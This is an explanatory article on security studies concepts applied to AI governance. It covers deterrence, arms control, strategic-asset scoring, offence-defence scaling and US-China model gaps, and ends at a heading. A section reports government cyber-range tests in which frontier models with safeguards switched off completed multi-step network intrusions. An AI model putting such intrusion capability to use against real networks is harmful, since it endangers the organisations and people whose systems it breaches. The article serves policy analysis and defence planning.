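# Security studies and AI governance: deterrence, dual-use technology and the control of strategic capabilities

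## What security studies brings to AI governance

Security studies is the branch of international relations concerned with how states protect themselves from one another. Much of its vocabulary, including deterrence, second strike, arms control and nonproliferation, dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had to work out how to live with each other's nuclear weapons. Officials and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power, the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the strongest models can break into computer networks. The vocabulary fits AI imperfectly because AI is mostly software, private companies build it, and the same model can draft a bank's contracts and help an army plan operations.

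### Relative power and the security dilemma

No authority stands above states to protect them from one another. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning only the absence of a common government. Because a state has to rely on itself, it must care how strong it is compared with others, as well as how well off it is. If a new technology makes one country 10 per cent richer and its rival 30 per cent richer, both gain, but the first has reason to worry because the second can turn its larger gain into weapons.

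The pursuit of relative power has no natural stopping point, and the current debate about slowing AI development is an example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay of December 2026, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measured capability. That may be right, but a theorist who stresses anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, could reply that a government that cannot see its rival's progress has good reason to want a margin and cannot easily say when it is large enough.

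In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Suppose neither state A nor state B wants war, and A trains a model to find and repair software flaws in its own power grid. The same model would find flaws to attack if pointed at B's grid. B can see that A has the model but not how A intends to use it, and A could break any promise not to attack, so B rushes to build one too. Both states have now spent money and become more exposed, and A takes B's new attack tool as proof that B was hostile all along.

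The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on two properties of the technology. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether the technology makes attacking or defending easier at a given level of investment. The other is distinguishability, which for dual-use technology means how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian one. If A's tool had only been able to make repairs, or if B had been able to check that A used it only for repairs, B could have stayed calm.

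States' beliefs about AI capabilities matter as much as the facts. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on competition over artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks. One contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a state might attack a rival's AI project out of fear that the rival is about to gain the means of a disarming strike, even if no such strike is technically possible.

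### Deterrence, and how it differs from compellence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely (denial). Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, put it as a comparison of costs and benefits in the attacker's mind. A simple version of that comparison is that an opponent attacks when

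p × G − C > S

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain from success, C the expected cost of attacking, and S the value of leaving things as they are.

In an invented example, an attack has a 0.6 chance of success (p), a gain of 100 if it succeeds (G) and a cost of 20 (C), so it is worth 40 to the opponent. If the status quo (S) is worth only 10, the opponent attacks. Denial lowers p, and better defences that cut it to 0.2 would reduce the attack's value to zero. Punishment raises C. An even chance of retaliation that would do 80 units of damage adds 40 to the expected cost, which also reduces the attack's value to zero. Mueller adds reassurance, which raises S. An offer to share technology, for instance, might make peace worth more than the 40 an attack would bring.

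Because all of these quantities are the opponent's own estimates, deterrence by threat has three conditions: capability, credibility and communication. The threatening state must be able to do what it threatens. In the nuclear case this means a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The opponent must believe that the state would carry out the threat, although doing so may be damaging or dangerous. The opponent must also know which actions would trigger the threat and what the state would then do, because otherwise it cannot take those consequences into account.

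Threats of retaliation are less credible against covert attacks because, as Mueller observes, the victim may never learn who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. In the example above, if doubt about the culprit halves the chance of retaliation from 50 to 25 per cent, the attack is worth 20 again and the opponent goes ahead. Deterrence by denial does not require identifying the attacker, so it is attractive where attacks are easy to hide. It is also hard to know whether deterrence is working, because it "succeeds when nothing happens", as the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels put it in a line quoted by Fujimoto and Benz, and an opponent may hold back for many other reasons.

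The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from compellence, which pressures an opponent to act. "Do not steal our model" is a deterrent demand, and the opponent can comply by doing nothing. "Shut down your training run" is a compellent demand. It needs a deadline, since the opponent could otherwise stall indefinitely, and a believable promise that the pressure will end once the opponent complies. It also requires the opponent to back down visibly, which leaders resist. For these reasons, most scholars expect compellence to be harder. Proposals for AI can combine the two. One that does is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

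### Nonproliferation and arms control

Nonproliferation covers measures that keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on what they build, deploy or use. A country can practise nonproliferation by refusing to sell a technology abroad, without the buyer's consent or any limit on its own stock. Under arms control, each side gives something up and wants to check that the other has done the same. New START, an arms control treaty, limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. In AI, a US ban on selling certain chips to China is nonproliferation, while a joint US-Chinese cap on the size of training runs would be arms control. Nonproliferation can make arms control harder, because a state that thinks others are trying to deny it a technology may be less willing to negotiate.

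Confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival of military exercises or exchanging information about research, are weaker than treaties. They reduce risk through openness but set no limits. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may be ready for these measures before they are ready for treaties.

The chapters of the RAND volume broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest explanation, which rests on a contrast with nuclear technology. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, and others can observe its infrastructure. Civilian and military AI are spread through the same economy and often work identically, so inspectors verifying a limit would have to see both military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow.

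Fujimoto and Benz still take nuclear arms control as their main model, but they list differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear work; AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical; and AI advances faster than negotiations do. The second difference needs qualifying, because the hardware that trains and runs AI models is physical.

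### What there is to control in an AI system

Developers make a model by running algorithms (training methods written as code) over large amounts of data on specialised chips. These chips provide compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that anyone who holds them can copy and run. Most developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

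| Part | Can others copy it? | What a government or company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No; each one needs a factory | Restrict sales, track locations, limit rentals |
| Data | Yes, at almost no cost once they have the files | Keep specialised data private |
| Algorithms | Yes, at almost no cost once someone publishes or leaks them | Keep methods secret |
| Weights | Yes, at almost no cost once they are out | Guard them before release; nothing can recall them afterwards |
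| Access over the internet | Only indirectly, by training on the answers | Identify, monitor and ban users |

Those who own AI hardware keep an advantage even when a model's weights are free to copy, because running a large model can take many chips. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Anyone can download them, but the set-up that the non-profit Mozilla describes for running the model requires 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (September 2026).

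Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a company hosting its own model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, users can remove the safeguards and run copies without monitoring. Open weights also let hospitals or firms keep their data in-house and let outside researchers study how a model works, so restricting release has drawbacks.

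Even when a model is available only through hosted access, other developers can copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three US security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

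Qian doubts that data or electricity, which are also often listed as strategic inputs, gives China much of an advantage. Laboratories in both countries use largely the same internet text, most of it Western, for the first stage of training. The later stages, which use a growing share of compute, need specialised data, some of which Chinese firms buy from outside suppliers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't provide compute without advanced chips and memory.

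### The main actors in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments matter most, but neither builds the leading models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The laboratories also understand their systems better than any regulator does. Relations between governments and companies can deteriorate. The Pentagon, for example, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to get dual-use technology to its armed forces faster.

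The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and others behind them. Their main Chinese counterparts are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, most of which publish the weights of their best models.

Both groups depend on the chip makers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives a ratio of sixteen to one. Both estimates show an American advantage, but its size is less certain.

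Chips are also often used by companies in other countries, which gives a role to states that host data centres. Chinese companies have long rented computing capacity elsewhere in Asia. After the United States tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, Z.ai delayed its releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Segal counts the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union among the middle powers that hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by holding part of the supply chain, whether data centres, energy, chips or talent.

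### How capable the models are, and how far China trails

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models. Mozilla estimated in September that the best closed models (those whose weights stay private) had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Security officials worry most about the models' ability to break into software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test in July in which the leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, wrote attacks that took full control in 20 of 41 cases built on flaws in Chrome's code. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in none. Open-weight models are still dangerous, though. Bogaart and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

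Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier usually count the days since a leading model first reached the same score. Using this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Ergo shows, "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories, though the same models often lead both.

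Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In May, it put the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models were six and a half months behind in December. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, although DeepSeek's own figures implied about two.

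The choice of tests explains much of the spread in these estimates. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train on their questions, which is harder with private ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so its results call for some caution, but the forum post's results point in the same direction. On cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported 6 to 7 months in November.

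Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, described the US-China gap in performance as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. However, a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points, or about 5 per cent, on an index where leading models score above 150.

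Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. Its successor overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index when it launched in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A month later, after new American releases and a change in the index's method, the successor scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In late November, Tom's Hardware projected that scarcer chips and stronger defences against distillation could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months.

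Most 2026 estimates of the gap fall between three and eight months, and the higher figures deserve more weight where the tests were private. All the estimates compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories' private models is unknown. The public figure is still useful to network defenders because it approximates how long they have to prepare before a capability now behind a company's safeguards becomes available to anyone with enough chips to run it.

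## How to tell whether an AI capability is strategically important

Officials call many technologies strategic, and the label brings money, trade restrictions and the attention of senior leaders. They seldom explain what it means. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition for goods and technologies alike. An asset is strategic if the country needs its top leadership to attend to it, because companies and individual military services would handle it badly on their own. They express this as a product:

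strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. For example, companies spend too little on basic research because other firms collect much of the profit. Nationalisation is the extent to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

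Because the factors multiply, a very low score on any one of them makes the overall score low. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so they need no special attention from a head of government. A new brewing technique may be hard to copy, but it barely affects national power. Discoveries in basic medicine are important and companies underfund them, but they soon help rivals too.

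Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. Cumulative externalities arise where early leaders are hard to catch. In aircraft engines, for example, Chinese firms still trailed after years of state support. Infrastructure externalities arise where benefits spread so widely that no single investor can capture them. Germany's navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. When British bombers came two days after the declaration of war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. Dependency externalities arise where suppliers and substitutes are few, so an enemy can cut off supply. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives factories.

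### Advanced chips and a consumer chatbot

Advanced AI chips are highly important because they train and run AI models, and armed forces need advanced chips for aircraft, radar and electronic warfare. They also involve all three kinds of externality. First, few firms can afford the research and the factories, and experience with one generation of chips helps a firm make the next. Second, better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots throughout the economy. Third, only a handful of factories can make them, and no single buyer has reason to protect the whole country against a loss of supply. In addition, a chip maker that sells to a rival state's laboratory keeps the profit without paying for any defences the sale makes necessary.

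AI chips also score high on nationalisation, because a chip in an American data centre cannot also be in a Chinese one. Segal puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Renting chips across borders lowers the score somewhat.

A consumer chatbot such as Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has some economic importance. Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The externalities are weak because ByteDance already has a commercial reason to invest in it and users can switch to a competitor in minutes. There may be a cumulative effect, since Ding and Dafoe observe that large platforms seem to gain from a feedback loop in which user data improves the models and better models attract more users.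 Nationalisation is low because people get the same help from the app in any country where it is available.

Suppose an analyst scores the chips 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chatbot 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the scores gives 0.648 for the chips and 0.024 for the chatbot, or about 4 per cent of the chips' result. Adding them would give the chatbot 38 per cent of the chips' total, and its popularity alone would make it look fairly strategic.

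The chatbot's low score applies only to the product. The model behind it may deserve a much higher score, because the same weights can also power a program that searches a network for weaknesses. Scores also depend on a state's goals. Ding and Dafoe note that a state seeking cultural influence might treat a dominant social media site as strategic. A chatbot that most of a country relies on for news could be strategic for the same reason.

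A common error is to treat too broad a category as strategic. In 1986 the United States designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard products with several suppliers, and the limits held back new European producers who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials should have focused on a few specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports. For AI, this means assessing particular chips or abilities, since "AI" and even "chips" are too broad.

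Officials also miss assets that look unimpressive. In 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets, and certifying a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. The Pentagon's lists of critical technologies ranked items by their value to weapons and so overlooked the fibre.

A high score doesn't settle what a government should do, because the three kinds of externality can call for opposite policies. American firms held about half the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell it to China exploits China's dependence, but it also costs those firms revenue that supports their lead, and European and Japanese competitors may pick up the sales. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that the US-Japan history doesn't prove that better labelling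 makes a country stronger, because too many other things changed at the same time. Their formula is most useful for exposing weak arguments, such as those that establish only importance.

### First invention or wide adoption

Importance is the hardest factor to judge for AI, because analysts disagree about how AI increases national power. Some think whoever first builds very advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Others think the countries that use AI most widely and skilfully will gain the most power.

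Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong case for the decisive lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, bringing hacking that cripples an opponent's forces, swarms of autonomous drones and weapons nobody has imagined. He also thinks automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, an economy would be nearly 14 times its original size, compared with about 1.3 times at 3 per cent.

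The argument holds only if the leader stays ahead, turns its lead into weapons or economic output before others catch up, and then uses these to get what it wants. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because AI capabilities, their use in the real economy and reinvestment of the gains reinforce one another and widen the gap. Without this feedback, others may catch up with an early leader.

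The size of the lead therefore matters more than who reaches a capability first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. If Aschenbrenner is right about the pace, a six-month lead, within the range of current estimates for public models, would be worth about five years of ordinary military progress. That is a large advantage, but the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly after 1945, although it had few bombs at first.

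Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* grants that a "wonder weapon", such as a disarming cyberattack, would change war dramatically, but says that powerful states would still face limits in turning military strength into the political results they want. This is a serious objection to the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive, but a weaker one to the claim that it would be very valuable. The objection also matters less if AI could threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

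Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who developed the strategic-assets test with Dafoe, argues that adoption matters. He distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread inventions across many kinds of production. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which has many uses but requires users to change how they work. Electric power spread through manufacturing only after complementary inventions such as the steam turbine, which followed the dynamo by about a decade. OpenAI researchers give military examples, including the marine chronometer, which engineers developed for merchant shipping. Its precise measurement of longitude then let European navies reach places that had been safe from them.

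Even analysts who think diffusion decides the contest disagree about who is winning it. In 2024 Ding found that China had an AI "implementation gap", citing its slow adoption of earlier information technology, its regulations and a shortage of skilled staff. The Cipher Brief article concludes that China is probably ahead, pointing to more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and to China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion. Download and robot figures are weak evidence, because a download does not show that a factory became more productive, and most industrial robots predate current AI models. Better measures would be the share of firms that use AI in their main work and how their output changed afterwards.

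*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power as artificial general intelligence arrives. Talk of a race makes it easy to forget the possibility of loss. The Cipher Brief article gives an example of this risk, criticising American strategy for ignoring the workers AI will displace. A country could lead in AI models and still become weaker if mass unemployment made it hard to govern.

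As a rough guide, the more a capability depends on changes around it, the less a short lead in inventing it matters. An AI system that plans military supplies needs accurate stock records, trained officers and new procedures, so the side that adopts it well will beat the side that invents it. Software that finds flaws in other software can start work the day training ends, so a short lead is most likely to matter in cyber capability. Officials who are unsure whether a lead will matter can prepare for both possibilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces, which would help the United States regardless of who reaches advanced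 AI first.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

A capability can be important without making anyone more likely to attack. Whether it makes an attack more likely depends partly on the offence-defence balance. In his 1978 article, Jervis suggested two ways to judge that balance. The first is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which bears on arms races. The second is to take existing forces as given and ask whether it is better to strike first or to wait, which bears on how dangerous a crisis will be.

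Jervis combined the offence-defence balance with distinguishability, which is whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. States that want peace are worst off when attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot tell the difference, because every state then has reason to arm and to strike early. They are safest when defence has the advantage and each side can see that the other is only defending itself. As the power-grid example showed, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a tool for finding software flaws is meant for attack or defence, so the danger it poses depends heavily on whether it favours attack.

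Critics have long objected that scholars define the offence-defence balance in different ways and cannot measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* proposed dividing what an attacker would need to spend to take territory by what the defender has spent on its forces. If the defender has spent $100 million and the attacker would need $300 million, the ratio is three, which favours defence. The ratio is harder to apply to computer networks, where there is no territory to take and a successful attack might mean anything from reading one file to shutting down a shipping port.

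A greater advantage for attackers does not always leave states worse off. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

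The offense-defense balance can also shift as both sides invest more, even if the technology stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' investments into the attacker's chance of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment by both sides helped the attacker up to a certain level and the defender beyond it, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

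An invented example shows how it can happen. A program contains ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. Each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, q, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it has found at least one flaw that the defender missed. Each flaw is open to the attacker with probability q × (1 − q), so the chance of a successful attack is

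1 − (1 − q × (1 − q))^10

| Share of flaws each side finds (q) | Average number of flaws open to the attacker | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. When both search moderately, the attacker finds several, and the defender has missed about half of them. When both search thoroughly, the attacker finds almost every flaw, but the defender has found almost all of them too. If AI makes searching easier for everyone, software moves from the first case toward the third. The danger is greatest at moderate effort, and more searching helps the defender only beyond that point.

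The result depends heavily on who gets the better model first. If the attacker gets it first and finds 99 per cent of the flaws while the defender still finds 50 per cent, an attack is almost certain to succeed. If the defender gets it first, the attacker's chance falls to 5 per cent. Once both have it, the chance is 9 per cent. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

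Safety returns only if defenders also make the repairs. Suppose each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, but the defender installs only 80 per cent of the available repairs. The chance of a successful attack is then 90 per cent, and further searching could not bring it below 89 per cent. In practice, developers also keep adding code with new flaws, which helps attackers. But two sides using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender benefits from repairing them promptly.

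### AI models on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models attack whole networks by giving them a goal and a starting point in simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

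These networks were easy by real-world standards because they contained deliberate weaknesses and, as AISI noted, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI then spent five months working with the American security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route through it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

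Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on each machine. The models started from a machine with network access but no passwords. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to do it.

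| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
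| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the count for GPT-6 Astra excludes a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

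Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A router error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. Criminals must first gain that access, often by tricking an employee. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked patches issued from September onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

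Most importantly, nobody was monitoring for intrusions. A real company may have a security operations centre, a team that monitors alerts and can disconnect a machine or lock an account. A model that works for 15 hours, trying out ideas as it goes, gives such a team many chances to notice it. Zero Energy did not measure detection or response, so it cannot show how often the Astra models would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

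Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI regards its results as a minimum because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them. The comparison between models is also more reliable than any single score. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the range that its successors solved on every attempt.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on real software and hardware. The success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. The improvement is therefore not limited to one simulated network.

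OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. First, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Second, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Diario TI reports that OpenAI gives both Astra models this rating. Zero Energy supports the rating under the second condition, although the target had no human defenders.

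Cyber capability of this kind clearly passes the strategic-assets test on importance. It also passes on externality, because companies spend less on security than the country needs when some of the harm from neglected repairs falls on their customers and suppliers. Whether it passes on nationalisation depends on how it is used. A secret flaw in a rival's power grid benefits only the state that knows about it, whereas a published repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including rivals. Using these models to attack is therefore more strategic, in Ding and Dafoe's sense, than using them to make general repairs. But the same model does both, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills increasingly arise as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so a government cannot easily encourage the useful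 abilities without the dangerous ones.

For now, developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the British government's work to use frontier models for cyber defence across the public sector. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' capability during 2027. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to disconnect old systems they cannot repair, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days.

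## How to choose which part of a dual-use technology to control

After officials decide that a capability is strategic, they must choose what to control. They cannot limit an AI model's hacking skill directly, only the things that produce or contain it, such as chips, weights or finished products. Calling AI dual-use doesn't help them choose, because almost every technology has civilian and military uses. States have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies, including warships and nuclear plants, but have failed to agree on others. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain the difference in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

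### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Rivals who agree to limit a weapon need enough information to catch each other cheating, but the inspections that supply it can also show an enemy where to strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, credits Vaynman and Andrew Coe with identifying this tradeoff as a primary reason arms control treaties fail. According to Vaynman and Volpe, two properties of a technology determine how severe the tradeoff is.

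Distinguishability determines how much monitoring a limit needs. They judge it by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, whereas many biological agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses too.
- Development pathways: shipyards built warships to special designs and mass-produced merchant ships, but one enrichment plant can make both reactor fuel and the core of a bomb.
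- Deployment patterns: by the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos at isolated sites and launched civilian rockets from well-known pads above ground.
- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn a civilian item into a military one, the more time others have to notice.

Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much an inspection would reveal. It depends on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, since cheaper technologies spread further. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately. For example, armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides controlling avalanches.

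Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making any. They may also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which weaknesses its other drones share, and how its companies make drone power systems. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns much less about the rest of the country's forces.

Combining the two properties gives four cases:

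| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Best prospects. Long-range missiles: the superpowers limited them in the 1970s without on-site inspections | Modest prospects, with restricted inspections or none. Warships: the 1922 Washington treaty capped tonnage, and each navy relied on its own intelligence |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow field. Nuclear technology: the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of civilian plants | "Dead zone", with the worst prospects. Anti-satellite weapons: talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989 |

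The nuclear case shows why integration matters. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on West Germany's nuclear industry. They raised no concern about secrets outside that industry, and they saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

### The evidence from 24 weapons technologies

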